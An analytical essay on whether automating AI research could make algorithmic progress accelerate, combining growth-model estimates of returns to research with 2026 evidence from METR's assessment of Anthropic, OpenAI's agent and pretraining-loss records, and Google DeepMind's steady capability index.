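Asking researchers how many chips they would trade for more labour is more informative than asking how fast they would work. Suppose a team values one researcher the same as 50 chips, and AI agents then double its research labour while its number of chips stays fixed. The team should now value the same amount of labour at about 35 chips if the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 2, 25 if it is 1, and only 12 or 13 if it is 0.5. Companies could ask this question every few months as their agents improve. A steep fall in the number of chips researchers would give up for more labour would show that computing power was becoming the scarce input, well before progress reached a ceiling.

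Outsiders have few such measurements. METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic and saw no sign that computing power would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

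## Whether better algorithms become harder to find faster than automation can find them

Even if automated designers replaced people entirely and had all the machines they needed, progress could still slow, because each improvement might take more work to find than the last. Improvements have become harder to find in many industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the rate of improvement in fields from agriculture to semiconductors with the research effort behind it, and found that progress per researcher had fallen sharply. Keeping up Moore's Law, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

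But progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Over the same four decades in which the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistor count. If chips had done the research, and twice the transistors had supplied twice the effort, research effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. Automated algorithm design could have a similar feedback loop, since better algorithms let the same machines run more automated designers.

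### The condition for acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI designer writes one research paper a month. After two papers, algorithms are twice as efficient, so the same machines can run two designers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two designers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four designers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of designers keeps doubling.

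If the second doubling takes only three papers instead of six, two designers finish it in a month and a half. If the difficulty keeps growing at this slower rate, every later doubling takes less time than the one before. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the previous one.

The same condition follows from a standard economic model of innovation. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R research effort. The growth rate of A, as a proportion of its current size, is

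k R^m A^(−b),

where k is a constant. The exponent m describes the benefit of having more researchers at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work: at m = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At b = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by about 30 per cent if research effort stays the same.

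If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of machines, doubling efficiency doubles the number of designers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(m − b). It rises over time if m is greater than b, or in other words if

r = m/b > 1.

The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, assuming effort grows steadily.

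Each doubling takes 2^(b − m) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases with m = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 30 days.

| | b = 0.5, so r = 1.2 | b = 0.9, so r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 123% |
| 2nd doubling | 28 days | 37 days |
| 5th doubling | 23 days | 69 days |
| 10th doubling | 16 days | 195 days |
| 20th doubling | 8 days | more than 4 years |
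| Total gain after 360 days | about 12 million-fold | about 80-fold |

At r = 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after about 15 months, as speed does in Moravec's model. The two cases are very different after a year but hard to tell apart early on, since they reach their second doubling only nine days apart.

The pace also depends on how much effort is duplicated. With no duplication (m = 1), an r of 1.2 would make each doubling take 11 per cent less time than the last, instead of 7 per cent. Eth and Davidson's illustrations leave out duplication, so for the same r they show progress speeding up or slowing down more sharply than the table does.

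### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected the following estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI.

| Field | What improved | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Computing power needed for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
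| Computer chess | Efficiency of the programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | Efficiency of the programs | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Efficiency of the programs | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | Number of steps on large problems | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. Epoch AI's range for r in image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so even in this field r could be above or below 1. The true uncertainty is wider because the estimate measures effort by the number of researchers, and their average ability may have changed.

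The figure for algorithms in general is the least reliable. It is 28 per cent a year, the median improvement in Sherry and Thompson's survey for problems with a billion items, divided by roughly 7 per cent a year, the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the median is a poor summary of a survey in which almost half of the algorithm families barely improved.

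Eth and Davidson then raise the estimates to account for two kinds of progress that the estimates mostly leave out. Better ways of fine-tuning a trained model, or of building software around it, multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. AI models also gain new abilities, in addition to doing old tasks with less computation, and counting these abilities might double r again. With these adjustments, their estimates of r range from about 1 to 4.

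A downward adjustment is also needed because computing power was growing throughout the periods studied. This growth allowed more experiments, and each new scale gave researchers new easy improvements to find. Neither would continue in the same way if computing power were fixed. Eth and Davidson therefore settle on a range of about 0.5 to 2. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and puts the chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent.

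The adjustments are guesses, and they are large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. The past data therefore support a value near 1 but don't establish whether r is above or below it.

Cunningham and colleagues get a similar result for language models more directly. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and the two main research inputs, staff and experiment compute, have all roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. But published estimates of algorithmic progress vary a lot. The same calculation gives an r of 2.1 if efficiency rises tenfold a year, as in one 2026 estimate for the whole development process, and about 0.4 if it rises 1.5-fold, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The small-scale figure may be the better guide to a world with fixed machines, though progress on matching GPT-2 has been much faster.

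These estimates are only for software. If AI also improved chip technology, Forethought would add the r values for the two loops, and it roughly estimates r for chips at 4. Total progress would then be much more likely to accelerate. However, a better chip design adds computing power only after factories have made the chips, so the chip loop takes longer.

### How strong the loop is today

While people still do part of the research, doubling algorithmic efficiency does not double research effort, so an r above 1 is not enough for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include the size of AI's contribution. They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of e, or 2.7. If each point raises research effort by a proportion u, progress accelerates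 when

r × 6.5 × u > 1.

With r = 1, u has to be more than about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

The best available figures suggest a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded.

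The futurist Ramez Naam puts the loop further below the threshold for sustaining itself. In a September 2026 essay for the blog Noahpinion, he calculated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to reach that threshold, even if the research were fully autonomous. He called the calibration tentative and said he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

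Much of the gap between these results could come from different views of how much AI has raised researchers' productivity. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula, with r = 1, to several possible increases over the same 16 points. Its last column uses unrounded figures.

| Increase in research productivity | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
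| 4-fold (estimate by Anthropic's engineers) | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2-fold (top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers) | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 1.4-fold (bottom of the range in the same survey) | 2% | 7 times |
| 1.3-fold | 1.7% | 9 times |

Naam's range corresponds to an increase of about 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold, which overlaps with what the workers in METR's survey reported. Part of his evidence is consistent with this range. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* notes that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. The number of experiments is an imperfect measure of research effort, because a well-chosen experiment counts the same as a useless one and a shortage of chips can limit how many are run. But it is harder to exaggerate than an engineer's impression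 of being four times as productive.

The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain acceleration over this period, but the margin is uncertain. If r were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, below the engineers' 9 per cent. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came in the last five points, the recent rate would be about 15 per cent a point, close to the threshold even at r = 1.

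In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They describe their calibration as "very loose" and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They list several things that could end such an acceleration early, such as shortages of data or computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

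### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The disagreement is partly about timing. The 9 per cent figure describes research in which people still make many of the decisions, while Eth and Davidson's r describes research after AI has taken over all of it. Because the last human tasks slow the whole process, the loop could be too weak now and strong enough once AI takes them over. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the threshold where gains in research productivity outweigh the growing difficulty of the work, not at a particular level of intelligence.

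Naam doubts that full automation would be enough, because he expects adding designers to help much less than it does in Eth and Davidson's example, where twice as many designers write twice as many papers. He mentions a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others that assumes an even larger effect, with twice the research labour making software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents show much smaller gains on hard problems, often logarithmic or worse.

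With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of designers adds the same amount to the pace of progress, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 designers would add no more than going from 100 to 1,000. If each doubling of efficiency also takes a fixed percentage more work than the last, the work required must eventually grow faster than the designers' output, however small that percentage is.

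OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem used around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours. This seems to favour large teams, but researchers would have to give the same problem to teams of different sizes to find out how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

Naam's evidence also affects r less directly than it seems to, because past data reveal only the ratio m/b, not m alone. If human researchers duplicated much of one another's work and algorithms still improved quickly, b must have been small. Weak returns to adding agents therefore lower r only if agents duplicate more work than people do. Copies of one model plausibly do, since they have the same training and tend to produce the same ideas. For instance, when Ma and colleagues asked language models for new cache rules, most of the answers resembled a few famous rules.

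Designers can also improve in quality, because a company can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model instead of running more copies of the current one. Tests that only add copies of a fixed model cannot measure this benefit, and Eth and Davidson's upward adjustments to r depend partly on it. The most useful experiment would compare these two uses of the same computing power on problems new to both groups of designers.

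### A one-off speed-up and sustained acceleration

Cheap designers can make progress much faster even if r is below 1. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every six months, Eth and Davidson's estimate for recent AI software, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by 100. At m = 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast, whatever the value of b. (A shortage of computing power for experiments would make the jump smaller.)

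At r = 0.67, progress then slows as improvements become harder to find. But it takes about 27 months to return to its old pace, and by then algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient, compared with about 23 times if efficiency had kept doubling every six months. So even when r is below 1, several years' worth of progress can happen in a few months before the pace falls back.

People often mistake forecasts of full automation for forecasts of sustained acceleration. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. If he is right, a large one-off speed-up is likely, but the successor might still take longer to produce the next improvement.

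Training time could still hold back acceleration, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with 10 times the effective computing power in a third of the time. Training time would then delay acceleration but not necessarily prevent it. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

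The exponents m and b may also change as research advances. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a step that uses half the computing power for training, training can become at most twice as efficient overall. Any acceleration would then stop unless AI learned to improve the other half.

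Physical and mathematical limits eventually end both kinds of progress. A fixed set of machines can carry out only so many operations, and for some tasks, such as matrix multiplication, mathematicians have proved a minimum rate at which the work must grow with the size of the problem. Near such a limit, r falls towards zero because more research achieves almost nothing. On a logarithmic scale, progress would trace a stretched S, steepening while r is above 1 and flattening once r falls below 1.

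Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to lie just above human ability. They expect the first AI systems that can do all AI research to take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain performs while a person grows up. If so, that is good evidence that training can become much more efficient, but it does not show how hard the improvements are to find. The value of r could fall below 1 long before algorithms came close to any physical or mathematical limit.

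## What AI companies' own records show in 2026

Most estimates of the returns to research come from years when people did nearly all the work. By autumn 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so their records can help show whether progress speeds up when people write less of the code. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled, and OpenAI reported large gains on two narrower measures. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up.

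| Company | Measure | Result | Explanation given | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Combined benchmark scores | Rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Mostly AI help with research | Most of the key evidence is secret |
| OpenAI | Agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October | More capable agents | Researchers choose which tasks to hand over |
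| OpenAI | Pretraining loss | Falling about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025 | Mostly long-term research and investment in computing power | The test text is all OpenAI's own code |
| Google DeepMind | Internal capability index | Steady rise | More computing power and organisational investment behind the best result | One of the company's leaders later stressed AI's contribution |

### Anthropic's faster progress

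METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with the company's data and staff. According to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, what Anthropic shared included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of its training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on agents and about 15 interviews.

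The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which from October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff thought a doubling of the pace of progress most likely on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

A single jump can look like a faster rate. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year, and one unusually good model then added an extra 9 points. The index would rise 19 points that year, 1.9 times the old rate, even if it returned to 10 points a year afterwards. thezvi acknowledges that Anthropic's public models alone could be read this way, as one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change.

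METR could test this reading because it also had scores for unreleased models. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate was 1.7 when Anthropic published it with Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding the new models raised it to 1.9. This makes a lone jump less likely, but a few models trained within months of one another aren't enough to tell how long the faster rate will last.

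### How much of it was due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff had not expected an acceleration, because they thought that with diminishing returns and so much progress depending on larger training runs, a marked one would require a remarkable increase in some other input. Infobae reports that they now attribute about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, although they consider this figure very uncertain and think other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025.

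If these central figures are right, AI's effect is smaller than the headline doubling. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, and added AI help accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without that help the pace would have been 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Anthropic had reached a similar view in its August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company held that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its models were nearing full marks on the tests it had used to reach that view. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The two positions are closer than they look because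 Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with an earlier period.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much research effort AI must have added. Suppose growth in training compute supplied half of the old pace and kept supplying the same amount. Better algorithms and data then had to supply 1.4 units of progress, up from 0.5. Without AI they would have supplied 0.68, so AI roughly doubled the rate at which they improved. If researchers never duplicated one another's work, this would take about twice the research effort. With the duplication assumed in the earlier examples (m = 0.6), it would take 3.3 times as much.

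Both numbers are well above the 1.3- to 1.6-fold increase implied by Naam's calculation, but below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers estimated. The loop may therefore be stronger than Naam thought, if benchmark progress is a fair measure.

METR's findings are the best evidence so far that people's time had been holding back progress. Progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster than before and AI mostly assisted researchers instead of replacing them. But computing power was still growing throughout, so the findings don't show what would happen if that growth stopped. They also don't show whether the acceleration will sustain itself, because after a year a one-off speed-up looks much like the start of a runaway. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

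thezvi goes further and says that a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. This assumes that AI will take over the remaining human tasks as smoothly as it took over coding. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR found AI unable as yet to make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Those contributions may be the hardest to automate.

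### What METR could not publish

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said Anthropic did this because the material was commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

Seeing the hidden evidence might not settle the argument. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, and members of METR's team disagreed with each other.

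Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. METR complained that Anthropic had made the acceleration look too small in the August report, so the company's interests don't seem to have inflated every figure.

### Why people misjudge their own productivity

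Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal Slack polls in October, people using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, partly because people put little thought into them.

A METR trial from 2025 shows how wrong such impressions can be. In the trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers'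 misjudgement is still relevant, because better tools don't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without them.

People may also count work they would never have done by hand. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make twelve charts in a day, and each would have taken a day without it. The work goes twelve times as fast, but without AI the researcher would have made only the one chart that mattered. A survey by METR (2026) tried to avoid this by asking about the value of people's work as well as its speed. It also asked how much money they would want for giving up their AI tools.

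Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain more strictly. Anthropic would have to be as happy with its present staff and AI as with no AI and technical staff who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood considered a gain this large very unlikely. A programmer who finishes code four times as fast but waits just as long for experiments and decisions would not meet this standard.

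In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. That criticism seems fair given the later index figures.

### Why lines of code mislead

In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware adds that the figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

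Kwa (2026), writing for METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold rise implies a large gain in productivity. If each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and the code is no wordier, standard economic models suggest that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions.

A simple formula shows how much depends on them. Suppose research output is

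Y = C^w × N^(1 − w),

where C is the amount of useful code, N is all other research work, and w is the weight of coding. The table shows how far output rises if the amount of code grows eightfold and the other work stays the same.

| Weight of coding, w | All the code is as useful as before | Half of the code adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| One third | 2 times | 1.6 times |
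| One half | 2.8 times | 2 times |

The formula also assumes that plentiful code can partly make up for a lack of ideas or computing time. If it can't, the gains are smaller than the table shows. An eightfold rise in code could therefore mean anything from a modest gain to a large one, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing what the code was for.

### What benchmarks may overstate

The index avoids these problems because it measures what finished models can do. But it concentrates on tasks that a program can check, which are also the easiest to train on. Anthropic's recurring test of making training code run faster is an extreme case. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, but the company's overall progress sped up by far less.

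AI-written code that passes a test may also still need a lot of human work. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 study of code changes that AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, though such a benchmark would give all of them full credit.

The index can speed up without much help from AI in research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own capability index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when AI models gave researchers far less help. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A near-doubling like Anthropic's could therefore have come from a new training method, and METR's case for AI as the main cause depends on other evidence, much of which is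 secret.

Epoch AI also looked for the earlier acceleration in four separate measures and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may have stayed steady because recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, training on particular kinds of task produced some of the acceleration elsewhere.

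METR also cautions that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before the acceleration. If its normal rate was 1.3 times the one METR used for comparison, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. But METR thinks the index has sometimes underestimated how much models' real-world abilities have grown.

Revenue is one measure that doesn't depend on a choice of test questions. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But combined growth can speed up even if no company's growth does, because the fastest-growing company makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts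 with 90% of the market and grows 3.5-fold a year, and the other grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people before June 2026. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at public prices. By comparison, a researcher's own eight-hour day would cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT speedrun.

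These figures measure effort rather than results, and an agent can work all day on a bad idea. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents succeeded 23 per cent of the time in March and 46 per cent in October. How much time the agents save also depends on how long people spend instructing and checking them. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, instructing and checking the agent takes half an hour, and a person has to do the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. The average time would be about 2.8 hours at a 23 per cent success rate, 2.1 hours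 at 46 per cent and 0.8 hours at 90 per cent. Agents that often fail therefore save little time, and making them more reliable would save much more.

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, which makes any trend hard to interpret. They may try harder tasks as agents improve, or learn which tasks suit agents. In its September analysis, OpenAI also used another AI system to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

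Agents seem to have relieved people of some troubleshooting. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of OpenAI's main internal help channels, and one support team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. That gave the team time to improve other systems.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had grown substantially since 2025, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

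The effect of a security restriction is better evidence of whether computing power was scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run its new Astra model in a more secure environment. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These percentages imply that total use in these workloads fell by about 2 per cent.

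Researchers must therefore have had plenty of other runs waiting. If they had been short of ideas, or of time to set up experiments, many of the chips would have stood idle. The replacement runs may not have been as valuable as the Astra ones. In August, OpenAI was short of computing power and of judgement about which experiments deserved it, but probably not of things to try.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

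OpenAI's record of pretraining loss measures algorithms and training more directly. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

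More computing power alone can hardly explain such a change. On an unchanged curve, loss falls in proportion to the number of times training compute doubles. If compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow about ten-million-fold a year for loss to fall seven times as fast. Much more likely, the curve became steeper, as it did with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, or the training data improved.

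The test also covers only OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would do better on the test without getting better at predicting other text. The sevenfold figure should therefore not count as sevenfold progress in general ability.

OpenAI attributes the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, not to its agents. The timing supports this, because loss began to fall faster in early 2026, when agents still worked fewer hours than people and succeeded at less than a quarter of the two- to four-hour tasks. The agents may have helped with coding and debugging, but they are unlikely to have come up with the main ideas.

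If OpenAI is right, algorithms can still improve abruptly when people do most of the inventing, provided they have years of earlier experiments to learn from. The result fits the premise that new algorithms depend on earlier computation. It is also a reason not to attribute every acceleration in 2026 to automation.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in October, even though AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

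People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. This figure includes a change whether a person wrote most of it or gave a single instruction, so it doesn't measure how much of people's time the changes took. If people had to do as much work on that 88 per cent as before, automating the other 12 per cent could make coding only 1.14 times as fast.

The simplest interpretation is that writing code was not DeepMind's bottleneck. Its engineers could produce code faster while researchers still waited for computing time or for someone to decide which results to trust. AlphaEvolve's savings, such as a 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time, are also too small to noticeably change the overall trend.

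Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the company's agents may also have improved after the October report.

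The two statements are compatible because AI can contribute without the pace increasing. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as in the earlier example with b = 0.5, then after efficiency doubles once, AI would have to make progress about 1.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be just to keep the pace steady. DeepMind's agents could therefore be doing valuable work without visibly accelerating progress, or they could be doing very little while larger training runs keep the index rising at the same pace. To tell which, the company would need to compare similar projects with and without agents, using the same amount of computing power.
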